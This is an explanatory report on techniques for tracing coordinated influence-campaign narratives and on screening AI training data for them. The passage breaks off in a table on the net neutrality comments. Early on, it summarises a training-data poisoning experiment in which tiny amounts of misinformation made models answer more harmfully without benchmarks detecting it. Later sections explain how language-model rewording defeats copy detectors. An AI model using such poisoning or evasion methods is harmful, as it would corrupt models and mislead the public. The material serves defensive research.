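# Methods for tracking narratives in influence campaigns and their use in screening AI training data

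## What influence campaigns repeat and what researchers can observe

An influence operation is an organised effort to shape what an audience believes, often with its source or coordination hidden. Governments, political parties, public relations firms and contractors run such operations. In most of them, many accounts or outlets repeat one message, some word for word and others in new wording or another language. Researchers at universities, technology companies and government agencies have developed methods for finding these repetitions and judging who is responsible for them.

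Most of these methods were developed for social media, but they might also help screen AI training data. AI companies train language models on web text, which can include text from influence campaigns. In *Puppets or partners?* (2026), Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues warn that a sustained campaign could pass its slant on to models trained on that text. They cite an experiment by Alber and colleagues, who replaced 0.001% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in medical training data with misinformation. The resulting models gave measurably more harmful answers, and standard benchmarks did not detect the change. The experiment used medical misinformation rather than political narratives, so it supports the warning only by analogy. Meta already filters content from known influence operations out of its training data, according to its *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), though it does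 not explain how it recognises that content.

### Influence operations and coordination

Definitions of an influence operation vary widely. The Carnegie Endowment's *What Makes An Influence Operation Malign* includes any organised attempt to affect an audience towards a specific aim, and lists advertisers, activists and celebrities among the practitioners. Smith, Pamment and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations*, add that the activities are coordinated and benefit the influencer, but this definition still includes ordinary advertising. Platforms use narrower definitions. Meta removes networks for "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", meaning that accounts work together under false identities to mislead people, regardless of what they post.

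Coordination means that several accounts or outlets publish under a common plan or from a common source, rather than agreeing independently. This is hard to measure. Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, reviewed 125 papers and found no agreed definition. Many of the papers define coordination as whatever their own detector picks up, such as a "surprising lack of independence" between users, or the same action within minutes. The field also lacks a null model, a statistical account of how alike unconnected people would look by chance, so any threshold for "too similar" is partly a guess.

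Mannocci and colleagues break coordination into actors, actions and intent. Actors can disguise themselves and hide their intent, but their actions are usually visible, so most detectors analyse those. Coordination also varies in how organised it is. One operator may control a network of automated accounts. In January 2021, small investors on the forum site Reddit organised themselves without a leader to push up the share price of the retailer GameStop. A viral trend can lead thousands of people to repeat the same phrase without any plan.

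Coordination and deception can occur separately. In June 2020, teenagers on TikTok reserved tickets en masse for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and then stayed away. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against them under its rule, since they used no fake accounts. Conversely, a person with one fake account can be inauthentic without coordinating with anyone. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) describes good results in detecting coordination but limited results in distinguishing authentic from inauthentic groups. A working coordination detector therefore flags fan clubs and activists along with state operations, and someone has to sort the results.

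### When two texts share a narrative

*Quantifying Narrative Similarity Across Languages* (Waight, Messing and colleagues, 2025) defines a narrative as one or more claims, arguments or frameworks about a specific event or subject. Two texts share a narrative to the extent that they make the same claims about the same events. Smith and colleagues use the word more loosely, for simple stories that carry a community's accumulated beliefs. The narrower definition is more useful for searching because a reader can check two texts against it.

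A narrative is narrower than a topic. *Clustering Document Parts* (Wang and Rambow, 2024) gives examples from a collection of posts and articles about the war in Ukraine. A tweet of 44 tokens, a forum post of 638 and a news article of 1,497 have little in common except the claim that Ukraine housed secret bioweapons laboratories. A tweet reporting Emmanuel Macron's condemnation of the invasion is about the same war but isn't part of that narrative. Wang and Rambow conclude that nobody can infer a campaign from a single document, because the evidence lies in the set of documents.

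Two writers can repeat the same narrative without both believing it. Waight and colleagues cite research by Oates and Ramsay on the 2022 Russian claim that neo-Nazis held influence in Ukraine's government. Dozens of stories on right-wing American websites repeated the claim. Mainstream outlets mentioned it even more often, but frequently to debunk it. Writers can also share a narrative without any contact, for example because they covered the same speech and quoted the same official. Waight and colleagues therefore treat similarity as necessary but not sufficient for showing that a narrative spread from one outlet to another. An analyst also needs to know which text came first and something about the context.

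### Forms of repetition

The simplest form of repetition is an exact copy. Copypasta is text that people post repeatedly, word for word or with small edits. A light edit changes a word or two, perhaps to suit a local audience or evade a filter. A template allows more variation because it is a fixed text with slots where the writer swaps words or phrases. Rewording expresses the same claim in a different sentence. Translation puts the claim in another language, so a search for the original words will find almost nothing. Someone with no tie to the campaign may also state the same view independently, which researchers could mistake for repetition.

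According to Kunst and colleagues, campaigns that wanted volume used to need rigid templates, and the identical posts made them detectable. People could reword posts by hand, as the paid commenters of China's "50 cent party" did, but this took labour. Language models remove most of that labour. In what Kunst and colleagues call "cyborg propaganda", an organiser issues one instruction, software writes a different post for each participant in that person's own style, and real people publish the results. Kunst and colleagues cite LogiVote, a commercial platform that writes unique comments for users to post and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal.

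It is harder to say how far campaigns have moved to using AI models to reword text. Meta found some generative AI in every network it describes from the first half of 2026, but a synthetic profile photo was enough to count. The EEAS (2026), the European Union's diplomatic service, found AI tools in one in four of the incidents it detected in 2025, but it also counted images, audio and video along with text. Neither figure measures how much campaign text a model has reworded.

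Copied text need not carry the campaign's message, either. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a website, IBI, whose operators published genuine articles under false names. One piece on migration governance, apparently from the Migration Policy Institute, appeared there under the name of an Australian professor of food science. OpenAI believes the operators wanted the site to look legitimate. A copy detector would correctly flag that article, but the match would not show what the site was for. A search for one narrative can miss part of an operation, because the same operation may push unrelated or even contradictory stories. Smith and colleagues note that the Russian state outlet Sputnik focused on Ukrainian corruption in its English coverage, while its Spanish service favoured hostility to the United States and vaccine conspiracies.

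### Six texts about an invented AI system

The texts below concern Veldra, a fictional AI system. Suppose that one contractor wrote the first four and placed them on four websites, a newspaper published the rebuttal, and the last text came from a real nurse who had read none of the others.

| Name | Text | Makes the original's claim? | Part of the campaign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Veldra, the AI system in our hospitals, secretly sends patient records abroad, and the health ministry has known since March. | Yes | Yes |
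| Light edit | Veldra, the AI system in our hospitals, secretly sends patient files abroad, and the health ministry has known since March. | Yes | Yes |
| Template variant | Veldra, the AI system in our clinics, quietly sends patient data overseas, and the health ministry has known since spring. | Yes | Yes |
| Paraphrase | Health officials learned in March that the hospital AI Veldra was quietly passing people's medical histories to recipients overseas. | Yes | Yes |
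| Rebuttal | Anonymous posters claim Veldra "secretly sends patient records abroad". Auditors checked hospital network logs and found no such transfers. | Quotes it and denies it | No |
| Nurse's post | I nurse on a ward with Veldra. It copies our patients' records to a foreign server; I told the ministry in March. | Yes | No |

The light edit replaces one word of the original. The template variant fills five slots differently ("hospitals", "secretly", "records", "abroad" and "March") and keeps the rest of the wording. An ideal method for finding narratives would link the nurse's post to the original, since both make the same claim about the same system. An ideal method for finding coordination would exclude the nurse's post, but it could not do so from the wording alone.

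### Measuring similarity and error

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or characters, and the overlap in n-grams between two texts measures copying. The original has 20 words, so it contains 18 three-word runs. The light edit changes "records" to "files", which breaks the three runs that include that word and leaves the other 15 intact, while the paraphrase shares no three-word runs with the original.

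To compare meanings, researchers use an embedding: a list of numbers, commonly several hundred long, that a model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meaning lie close together. Cosine similarity then measures how closely two lists point the same way. For lists a and b,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

where the top line multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths. Imagine a model with only two numbers per text, which gives the original (3, 4), the paraphrase (4, 3) and a soup recipe (4, −3). Each list has length 5. The original and the paraphrase score (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, and the original and the recipe score (12 − 12)/25 = 0. Real scores are rarely so obliging. The rebuttal is about the same system and the same records, so it may well land close to the original too.

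Precision and recall also measure how well a search performs. Precision is the share of flagged items that are correct, and recall is the share of true items that the search flags. If 20 pages in a collection make the Veldra claim, and a search flags 16 pages, 12 of them correctly, precision is 12/16, or 75%, and recall is 12/20, or 60%. Raising one tends to lower the other. Waight and colleagues found that matching exact text misses the vast majority of shared narratives, while grouping by topic or general meaning produces many false matches. They add that earlier studies seldom reported either number on fresh data, so these weaknesses went largely unnoticed.

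### Four kinds of evidence

An investigator may have the text itself, the account or outlet that published it, the time of publication, and the technical infrastructure behind it.

An analyst can learn from a text which claim it makes, how closely its wording matches other texts, and often which audience the writer had in mind. The text is poor evidence of who the writer was. Smith and colleagues say that analyzing content and political setting is more interpretive than technical analysis, and they want the two combined.

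Researchers can look for relationships between accounts and outlets by checking who forwards whom, which followers they share, and whether a supposedly local channel mostly reposts someone else's material. Smith and colleagues describe Telegram channels that presented themselves as local to Ukrainian regions such as Zaporizhzhia but reposted narratives tied to Russian-linked channels. Meta says behavioural, technical and network signals led to every removal of an influence network in the period, and argues that AI cannot fully mask these signals. The claim is credible because Meta has private data on its own users. Outside researchers have less data because platforms restricted their access in 2024 and 2025.

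Publication times show the order in which posts appeared and how they were spaced. If several channels publish identical phrasing within minutes of one another, a shared schedule is a better explanation than chance. If a story appears on an aggregator before it appears at its supposed source, someone has probably disguised its origin. Publication times can also rule out copying, because an outlet cannot have copied an article that did not yet exist.

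Infrastructure includes domain registrations, server addresses, security certificates, advertising accounts and payments. A lookup in WHOIS, the public record of domain registrations, links the site fondfbr.ru to the Foundation for Combating Repression, a Russian organisation with reported ties to Yevgeny Prigozhin's network. Two sites may share a server by coincidence, but repeated matches across a group of sites are much less likely to be coincidental. Smith and colleagues rate financial records among the clearest links to whoever controls an operation, but also among the hardest to get without the access a platform or police force has.

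Even investigators with good access often cannot identify who is responsible for an incident. The EEAS documented 540 incidents in 2025, involving 10,500 websites and social media channels. It attributed 29% of the incidents to Russia and 6% to China, which leaves about two thirds without a public attribution.

### What a pretraining corpus records

A pretraining corpus is the large body of text on which developers first train a language model, and much of it comes from the web. A common starting point is Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has archived web pages since 2007 and usually releases a new crawl every month or two. Hugging Face built its public corpus *FineWeb* from these crawls, and the crawl of April 2024 alone held 2.7 billion pages. At that size, even a small error rate can produce far more false alarms than correct results. Suppose 1,000 of those pages belonged to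 a campaign, and a detector found them all but also wrongly flagged one in every 10,000 other pages. It would return about 270,000 false alarms, and its precision would be below 0.4%.

A typical FineWeb record holds the text, the page's address, the date of the crawl, the language, the length in tokens and a pointer to the archive file. It has no field for an author, an account, followers or shares. An investigator can use the pointer to find the raw file, which may contain a byline or a publication date. Hugging Face explains that the raw archive keeps the full page code and details of the request, which Common Crawl's text-only version drops. Hugging Face's *Ultra FineWeb L1* also keeps an archive identifier for each page, along with the crawl time to the second.

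That precise timestamp is a little misleading, because it records when a machine fetched the page, not when the page was published. In sample rows of Hugging Face's *fineweb edu*, a subset of educational pages, the date field is empty and only the name of the crawl remains. One row contains a leaflet for parents marked "Updated March 2011" that was crawled in 2013. If the contractor's four Veldra texts had appeared online within a minute of one another, the corpus might date them months apart or in the wrong order.

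The number of copies may also be missing. Developers commonly deduplicate their data before training, which means removing identical or nearly identical documents. The original and the light edit could then be reduced to a single page, with no record of the other. Some corpora do keep a record, such as one on Hugging Face that stores each text with a count of its duplicates and the size of the group of near-copies it came from.

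After the text itself, the web address is the most useful evidence left. It identifies the outlet, and an analyst can look up the domain in registration records outside the corpus if those records still exist and the owner did not use an intermediary to conceal their identity. For a post on a large platform, the address may identify only the platform. Most methods for following a narrative and identifying its source were designed for much richer evidence. Which of them still work when only the text, the address and a rough date remain?

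## Detecting copied and lightly edited text

Copying is the easiest form of repetition to detect when little data survives, because an analyst can find it from the text alone. In most copy-detection methods, the analyst cleans the texts, cuts them into n-grams or single characters, scores pairs of texts for overlap and keeps the pairs that pass a threshold. The analyst then joins the matching pairs into groups and, where the data names authors, links the authors whose texts match.

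### Cleaning and cutting the text

Two copies of a post may differ only in a tracking link, an emoji or the name of the user they address, and cleaning the text removes such differences. *Unmasking information manipulation* (Richard, Giordani and colleagues, 2023) describes how this is done at VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference. The agency deletes links and user mentions. Before comparing letters, it also deletes emojis, punctuation and spaces, and converts the text to lower case. Many copies are then identical strings, which a computer can find by sorting.

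Web pages also carry menus, notices and disclaimers, which can make unrelated articles look like copies. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 6,877 outlets for near-copies. The articles came from CC-News, Common Crawl's collection of news pages, so the test conditions were close to those of a pretraining corpus. In a labelled sample of 150 matching pairs, 27 were false, and all 27 shared boilerplate such as a login page or a paywall notice. Deleting every line that occurred in at least 20 articles raised precision from 82% to 97% but also lost seven genuine matches. An AI assistant drafted the labels, but two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs blind and agreed every time on whether one text depended on the other.

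The analyst also has to choose the length of the n-grams. Changing one word breaks up to n runs of words, so shorter runs survive more editing, but unrelated texts share them more often. The light edit of the Veldra text keeps 15 of 18 three-word runs, but only 11 of 16 five-word runs, the length that Metales and colleagues use.

### Scoring a pair

Jaccard overlap is the number of n-grams that two texts share, divided by the number of different n-grams in the two together:

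$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The original and the light edit share 15 three-word runs out of 21 different ones, so J = 15/21 = 0.71.

Cosine similarity works on n-grams as well as on embeddings. Each text becomes a list of counts, with one entry for every n-gram in the collection. If no n-gram occurs twice in the same text, the cosine formula reduces to

$$\cos(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{\sqrt{|A|\,|B|}}$$

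which gives 15/18 = 0.83 for the same pair.

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, ignores words and counts letters. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer text puts it on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1:

$$d(x,y)=\frac{\text{edits}(x,y)}{\max(|x|,|y|)}$$

Without spaces and punctuation, the original has 102 letters. Turning "records" into "files" takes six edits, so d = 6/102 = 0.06.

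| Compared with the original | Shared three-word runs | Jaccard | Cosine | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light edit | 15 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| Template variant | 9 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Paraphrase | 0 | 0 | 0 | Above 0.31 |
| Rebuttal | 3 | 0.09 | 0.17 | Above 0.31 |
| Nurse's post | 0 | 0 | 0 | Above 0.31 |

Whether the template variant counts as a copy depends on the measure. It needs 28 letter edits out of 102, or 0.27, which is within VIGINUM's limit of 0.31, so VIGINUM would count it as copying. Its Jaccard overlap of 0.33 would be below most thresholds. The measures disagree because the five swapped words are scattered through the sentence, which breaks half of the three-word runs but leaves most of the letters in place.

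Jaccard also falls quickly when the two texts differ in length. Suppose an article with 450 three-word runs contains the whole original. All 18 of the original's runs match, but J = 18/450 = 0.04, while the cosine is 18/√(18 × 450) = 0.20. Whenever one text contains all of the other, the cosine is the square root of the Jaccard overlap, so it shrinks more slowly as the longer text grows. A threshold of 0.5 would still miss this article under either measure.

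Without a null model of how similar unconnected texts should be, analysts usually set the threshold from labelled examples or by judgement. The exact value matters little for news articles. Metales and colleagues chose a Jaccard overlap of 0.6 before labelling anything. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 reduced the share of articles with a near-copy only from 19.9% to 17.4%, because most reprints were almost complete. The threshold matters much more for short texts. With five-word runs, the light edit has a Jaccard overlap of 11/21, or 0.52, and would fall below the 0.6 threshold although only one word has changed. The same change in a 500-word article would leave an overlap of 0.98.

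### Avoiding most of the comparisons

A collection of n texts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 200,000 articles make about 20 billion pairs. Richard and colleagues computed edit distance for all pairs of 1,000 messages in 2 minutes and 40 seconds on one processor core. At that rate, 20 billion pairs would take about 74 days, and news articles would take longer because they are much longer than the messages. Ratcliff-Obershelp matching, another way to compare strings, took seven and a half hours on the same 1,000 messages.

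One shortcut is to sort posts by time and compare each only with the next few. Shafin and Carbunar (2025), in *Duplicating Deceit*, tried this on 5 million posts from accounts that had spread misinformation in India. Ratcliff-Obershelp matching found 42,820 duplicate posts when it compared each post with the next 10, and 172,635 when it compared each with the next 100. Their own method, which groups embeddings across the whole collection at a very strict threshold, found 514,958. The methods also measure similarity differently, so the window does not explain the whole gap. But a small window clearly misses many duplicates, since widening it tenfold quadrupled the number found. The shortcut would work even less well on a pretraining corpus, because crawl dates do not reliably show the order of publication.

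MinHash is a better shortcut for large collections. A hash function turns an n-gram into a number that looks random but is always the same for that n-gram. MinHash applies the function to every n-gram in a text and keeps only the smallest number. Each n-gram in two texts combined is equally likely to receive the smallest number, and the texts have the same smallest number exactly when the n-gram that received it occurs in both. The chance of a match therefore equals the Jaccard overlap. Metales and colleagues repeat this 64 times, which reduces each article to 64 numbers, and use the share of matching numbers to estimate the overlap. For a true overlap of 0.6, the typical error is about 0.06.

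Even with short signatures, 20 billion comparisons are too many. Locality-sensitive hashing solves this by sorting the texts into buckets so that similar ones are likely to meet. Suppose an analyst divides the 64 numbers into 16 bands of four. Two texts land in the same bucket if they agree on all four numbers in at least one band, and the computer compares only texts that share a bucket. The chance that a pair with Jaccard overlap J meets in this way is

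$$1-(1-J^4)^{16}$$

The chance of being compared is 99% for the original and the light edit, 18% for the template variant, and about 0.1% for the rebuttal. The computer therefore skips nearly all unrelated pairs, but also most pairs that resemble the template variant, and no later step can recover them. Using more bands with fewer numbers in each would catch more of these pairs but also produce more useless comparisons.

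With this method, Metales and colleagues linked 37,705 of the 200,000 articles in their sample (18.9%) to a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the corpus and left out many of the matching articles.

### Grouping the matches and linking their authors

A US State Department tool illustrates the rest of the procedure. The department's *AI Inventory* (2024) credits the tool to the analytics team of its Global Engagement Center, the office for countering foreign disinformation. According to the department's two-page description, *Text Similarity Analysis* (October 2024), the analyst can choose between two ways of turning a text into numbers. Bag-of-words counts how often each word occurs and ignores word order. Word embeddings place words near each other if they are used in similar contexts. The tool then calculates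 cosine similarities, and the analyst sets a similarity threshold between 0 and 1.

The department illustrates the choice between word counts and embeddings with three sentences: "Russia is bombing Ukraine", "Russia continues bombing the Ukraine region" and "Russia is attacking the Donbas region". With word counts, the first sentence has a cosine similarity of 0.61 with the second and 0.41 with the third. With embeddings, all three would score as very similar. The department recommends word counts for finding duplicates, which is reasonable for long texts but risky for short ones because word counts ignore word order. For example, "Ukraine is bombing Russia" would score a perfect 1.0 against the first sentence.

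The tool next puts texts A, B and C in the same group if A resembles B and B resembles C, even if A has little to do with C. Metales and colleagues found that this problem was mild in their news data. Among groups of three or more articles, 5% contained a pair below the threshold, and none contained a pair with an overlap below 0.3. Looser thresholds or shorter texts would make the problem more likely.

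Finally, the tool lists pairs of authors who published similar texts and measures the strength of each link by the number of those texts. An analyst can study the list as a network. In a pretraining corpus, the web domain would have to stand in for the author.

The main limits the department acknowledges are speed and memory, because the tool compares each text with every other. The department mentions efficiency improvements but does not describe a method like MinHash. It also does not report precision or recall, so outsiders cannot tell how often the tool was right. Improvements are unlikely because the department has shut down both the Center and its successor, according to Particle.news' *State Department Finalizes Dismantling of GEC Successor Framework*.

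### VIGINUM's three distances

Unlike the American method, the French method also labels how one message differs from another. Richard and colleagues calculate three distances for each pair of messages, and 0 means closest on all three.

The semantic distance compares embeddings. It converts their cosine similarity into an angle and divides by π:

$$\Delta_{\text{semantic}}=\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\big(\cos(a,b)\big)$$

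In the imaginary two-number model from the previous section, the original and the paraphrase had a cosine of 0.96, which gives a semantic distance of 0.09. The original and the soup recipe had a cosine of 0, which gives 0.5. The language distance is 0 if both messages are in the same language and 1 if they are not. The grapheme distance is the normalised edit distance, or edits divided by the longer length. (Richard and colleagues print that formula subtracted from 1, which would make it a similarity, but their thresholds only make sense for the distance.)

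Their published algorithm applies the distances in this order:

1. If the grapheme distance is below 0.31, label the pair "copy-pasta".
2. Otherwise, if the semantic distance is below 0.33, label it "rewording" if the languages match and "translation" if they differ.
3. Otherwise, report no match.

The written description in the same paper puts meaning first, then language, then letters. The order can change the label. A short Spanish post and its Portuguese translation may differ by only a few letters, so the algorithm would label them copy-pasta, but they would count as a translation under the written description.

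To set the thresholds, Richard and colleagues built a test set from 300 real messages: English tweets about disasters, French book reviews and *Huffington Post* headlines. They used ChatGPT to lightly edit and reword the messages, and DeepL to translate them into ten languages. This gave 3,000 lightly edited pairs, 3,000 reworded pairs and 3,000 translated pairs, to which they added 3,000 unrelated pairs as controls. With a semantic threshold of 0.33, the method separated pairs with the same meaning from unrelated ones with 99.2% precision and recall. Edit distance with a threshold of 0.31 then separated copy-pasta from rewording with about 93% precision and recall.

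Those scores probably overstate how well the method works on real collections. Richard and colleagues chose the thresholds that worked best on the same pairs used to calculate the scores, and three quarters of those pairs were true matches, whereas almost every pair in a real collection is unrelated. Their next dataset had 21,071 posts after cleaning, or up to 222 million pairs, so wrongly matching even 1% of unrelated pairs would produce about 2 million false matches. For that dataset, they made matching stricter by lowering the semantic threshold to 0.2, which raises the required cosine similarity from about 0.51 to 0.81.

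The posts came from a network that Twitter removed in 2021 for promoting the Venezuelan government's narratives. The method flagged 177 of the 239 accounts and 2,159 posts, about a tenth of all the posts. Among the flagged posts, it found 9,381 copy-pasta pairs, 7,887 translation pairs and 1,047 rewording pairs. The accounts fell into two main clusters. A cluster of 17 accounts used copy-pasta and translation to post only about Alex Saab, a businessman linked to the Venezuelan presidency. A cluster of 152 promoted Mexican politicians, drinks brands and the television series *The Walking Dead*. Cryst and colleagues had earlier found the same two groups using a different method, which is good evidence that the clusters are real.

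The test is weaker evidence that the method would work on an unsorted collection. Twitter had already judged these accounts to be coordinated, so the test could not measure how many innocent users the method would flag. Richard and colleagues also relied on account data, which a pretraining corpus lacks, to confirm that the small cluster was coordinated. Its members had all joined between 4 and 9 May 2021 and posted in the same six-hour window.

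There is also some reason to doubt the rewording label. VIGINUM's February 2025 report, *Défis et opportunités de l'intelligence artificielle dans la lutte contre les manipulations*, gives an example. One post says very little time remains until the big moment, and the other asks for time to pass faster, just for today. Both carry a hashtag for *The Walking Dead*. The posts make different claims, and two excited fans could easily have written them separately.

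The two embedding models in the 2023 study are now old. Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, the better of the two, dates from 2019, and OpenAI's ada-002 dates from 2022. VIGINUM released the method as free software, called *D3lta*, in February 2025, but it still uses the 2019 model by default. The documentation shows how to substitute a newer model, but it keeps the same thresholds after the switch and gives no accuracy figures. Reusing the thresholds is questionable, because the best semantic threshold in the original test was 0.33 for one model and 0.2 for the other. The release includes a harder test set of about 1.5 million pairs, 99% of them unrelated, which researchers could use to compare newer models.

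In the documentation's sample output, the software labels "Les chats sont gris" (cats are grey) and "Les chats ne sont pas gris" (cats are not grey) as copy-pasta. The negation accounts for five of the second sentence's 21 letters, a distance of 0.24. The software also labels the negated French sentence as a translation of "Cats are grey". If someone rebutted a campaign's slogan by inserting "not", the software would therefore group them with the campaign.

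### Copying in the IRACopyPasta campaign

In October 2019, Facebook removed 50 Instagram accounts that posed as American activists of opposing politics, from Black activists to Confederate sympathisers. François, Nimmo and Eib (2019) examined the accounts for the research company Graphika in *The IRACopyPasta Campaign*. Facebook had concluded that the operation originated in Russia and showed some links to the Internet Research Agency (IRA), the "troll farm" that targeted the 2016 US election. Accounts in the same subgroup repeatedly posted the same material within hours or days of one another, which a copy detector could pick up.

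The operators mostly copied from real people. François and colleagues suggest that this helped the accounts blend in and reduced the risk of telltale mistakes in English. One account posted an abridged Wikipedia passage about the Sten gun and a paragraph that first appeared in *The Atlantic*. Another repeated posts from Bernie Sanders's account. When copying longer texts, the operators often rearranged paragraphs from different parts of the source or left out large sections.

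Rearranging whole paragraphs breaks n-grams only where the paragraphs join, so Jaccard and cosine similarity stay high, while edit distance rises steeply. Cutting most of an article lowers Jaccard similarity more than cosine. Many other posts were screenshots of tweets, which a text detector would miss unless software first extracted the words.

Even a perfect detector of copied text would have led investigators to Wikipedia, *The Atlantic* and Sanders, none of whom were involved in the operation. The accounts also reused old IRA memes, but François and colleagues call this weak evidence on its own, because public archives hold those memes and spammers had recycled them too. They gave more weight to a few cases in which the operators had found the original photograph and rebuilt a meme without the IRA's watermark, because that took effort and suggested that someone wanted to hide the connection.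 They still did not attribute the operation to the IRA on the basis of reused content.

### What copy detectors miss and wrongly catch

Word matching fails almost completely on reworded text. Metales and colleagues edited 200 articles as a client newspaper might, removing the agency credit and the first line and cutting the last 30%. Their detector linked 92% of these reprints to the originals. They then had three language models (Phi-4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) rewrite the same articles while keeping every fact, name and number. The detector linked none of the 600 rewrites, so evading it does not take an advanced system.

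Older rewording tools and human editors also make copied text harder to detect. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reports that passages reworded by automatic "spinning" software often fell below the reporting threshold of commercial plagiarism checkers, although longer passages were easier to catch. *Rewrite the News* (2026) found reused material in 52% of articles from one news agency, STA, mostly as paraphrase or as text assembled from several sources.

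VIGINUM says rewording messages with AI helps operators avoid copy-pasta, which platforms easily detect and penalise. Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes at least 400 accounts on X that used language models to produce subtly varied versions of the same political messages. These small changes may still leave enough shared wording for a detector to find, but a full rewrite usually will not.

Very short texts pose a different problem because people often write the same few words independently. Richard and colleagues drop messages of fewer than 30 letters, and Shafin and Carbunar drop those with fewer than four different words. In the Venezuelan data, the length filter cut 39,514 posts to 21,071, so any campaign that relied on slogans would have largely disappeared. The cutoff is harder to choose for Chinese because each character carries more information than a letter. Richard and colleagues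 say the edit-distance threshold should be lower for such languages, but they don't give a value.

Innocent copying is harder to filter out because the texts do match. Of the 123 genuine copies in the sample that Metales and colleagues labelled, 52 were news agency stories, 40 came from newspapers with the same owner, 22 were other licensed material, 8 reproduced press releases, and one was an article that another outlet had republished. A detector with 97% precision for copying could therefore have near-zero precision for covert campaigns.

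Quoting a claim can make a rebuttal look like a copy of it. The Veldra rebuttal scored low because it quoted only five words of the claim. If a rebuttal quoted all 20 words and added 20 of its own, its Jaccard overlap with the original would be 0.47 and its cosine 0.69, both higher than the template variant's. Headlines cause a similar problem on social media, where people who share an article often post its headline unchanged.

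Even people who repeatedly copy false stories may not be running a hidden operation. Shafin and Carbunar classified fewer than 1% of their 5,493 accounts as bots, though their strict cutoff may have missed some. Many of the most frequent copiers belonged to clusters aligned with one of India's two main parties. Text matching cannot show whether they were following instructions or were enthusiastic supporters copying one another.

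An analyst can reduce false alarms by removing quotations, headlines and known agency stories before matching. But governments also run news agencies, and newspapers openly reprint their stories, so removing agency stories could delete the state-written text the analyst wanted to find.

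## Detecting templates and shared scripts

Someone who fills in a template deliberately changes some of the words, so two versions look less alike than two copies. But the unchanged words still appear in the same order, and an analyst who collects enough versions can reconstruct the template. The same is true of a shared script, which is an article that a central office writes and each outlet trims or adapts before printing.

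### Recovering the skeleton and its slots

The analyst works in four steps:

1. Group texts that look alike, using a loose threshold to keep heavily altered versions.
2. Align the texts in each group word by word. This works like edit distance, but with words in place of letters, and it leaves a gap where one text lacks a word that another has.
3. Mark the positions where nearly every text has the same word. These words are the skeleton. (Requiring every text to agree would let one stray text in the group ruin the result.)
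4. List the words that occur at each of the other positions. These are the slots and their options.

Suppose the contractor in the Veldra example used this template: "Veldra, the AI system in our [place], [manner] sends patient [material] [destination], and the health ministry has known since March."

| Slot | Options |
|---|---|
| Place | hospitals, clinics, surgeries, wards, infirmaries |
| Manner | secretly, quietly, covertly, silently, discreetly |
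| Material | records, files, data, notes, histories |
| Destination | abroad, overseas, offshore, elsewhere, externally |

A template with four slots and five options for each can produce 5⁴ = 625 versions, but an analyst needs only a few of them to recover the template. If software fills the slots at random, a sample of ten versions will miss two of the 20 options on average. A sample of 20 will include every option about 79% of the time. The analyst can then write a regular expression, a search pattern that accepts any of several words at a given position, and use it to find versions that nobody has seen yet.

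Matching whole documents works much less well. Each version differs from 256 of the other 624 in all four slots. Two versions that differ this much share 10 of the 18 three-word runs in each, a Jaccard overlap of 10/26, or 0.38. With a threshold of 0.6, a detector would link each version to only 48 others. If all 625 versions were in the collection, chains of close matches would still join them into one group. If the contractor published only ten, each would match fewer than one of the others on average, and the detector would probably fail to group most of them together.

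Yet all 625 versions end with the same eight words, "and the health ministry has known since March". A search for that phrase finds them all, and it still works if the contractor puts the sentence in a longer article, where the overlap between whole documents would be close to zero. The phrase needs to be distinctive, though, and this one could also appear in an honest report about a contaminated vaccine.

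### Following altered quotations

Phrase tracking began with quotations. In *Meme-tracking and the Dynamics of the News Cycle* (2009), Leskovec, Backstrom and Kleinberg collected quoted phrases from about 90 million news articles and blog posts published around the 2008 US presidential election. Journalists shorten quotations and alter them slightly, so a search for one exact wording would miss many uses. For example, Sarah Palin's remark that Barack Obama was "palling around with terrorists" circulated in many lengths.

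Leskovec and colleagues linked each phrase to longer phrases that contained nearly all of its words in order. Chance resemblances also linked unrelated quotations, so they deleted the weakest links until every phrase led to a single longest version. They treated each remaining group as one quotation and used publication times to plot how attention to it rose and fell. Attention typically peaked on blogs about two and a half hours after it peaked on news sites.

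Researchers have since used quotations to look for state influence. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media via causal inference* estimated how often one outlet used a quotation because another had already used it, not just after it. When other Russian outlets used a quotation after Russian state-controlled media had, the paper estimated that the earlier use was the cause in an average of 24.2% of cases. The figure was similar, at 24.7%, for Radio Echo Moscow, which the paper presents as an example of an independent outlet under this influence. Such estimates depend on knowing which outlet published first, so they can't be made from crawl dates.

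An analyst can group the variants of a template using only their text. But a template's fixed words rarely appear in quotation marks, so the analyst has to compare every run of words instead of a short list of quotations. This produces far more candidate matches, most of them stock phrases.

### The net neutrality comments

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies more for faster speeds. The proposal drew more than 22 million public comments, which Jeff Kao analysed in a HackerNoon article that year.

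Kao removed exact duplicates, which left 2,955,182 different texts, and represented each text by the average of its word embeddings. Words such as "urge" and "encourage" have similar embeddings, so swapping one for the other barely changes the average, and versions of one template stay close together. Clustering produced nearly 150 groups. In the largest group that favoured repeal, almost every comment was different, but the tone and meaning hardly varied. Kao used regular expressions to line up the words and found 1.3 million comments built from one template, with no version appearing more than twice.

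Quartz printed several of these comments. Lining up the main request in three of them looks like this:

| Request | Verb | Whose | Noun | Purpose | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| urge the commissioners | overturn | Obama's | order | to control | the Internet |
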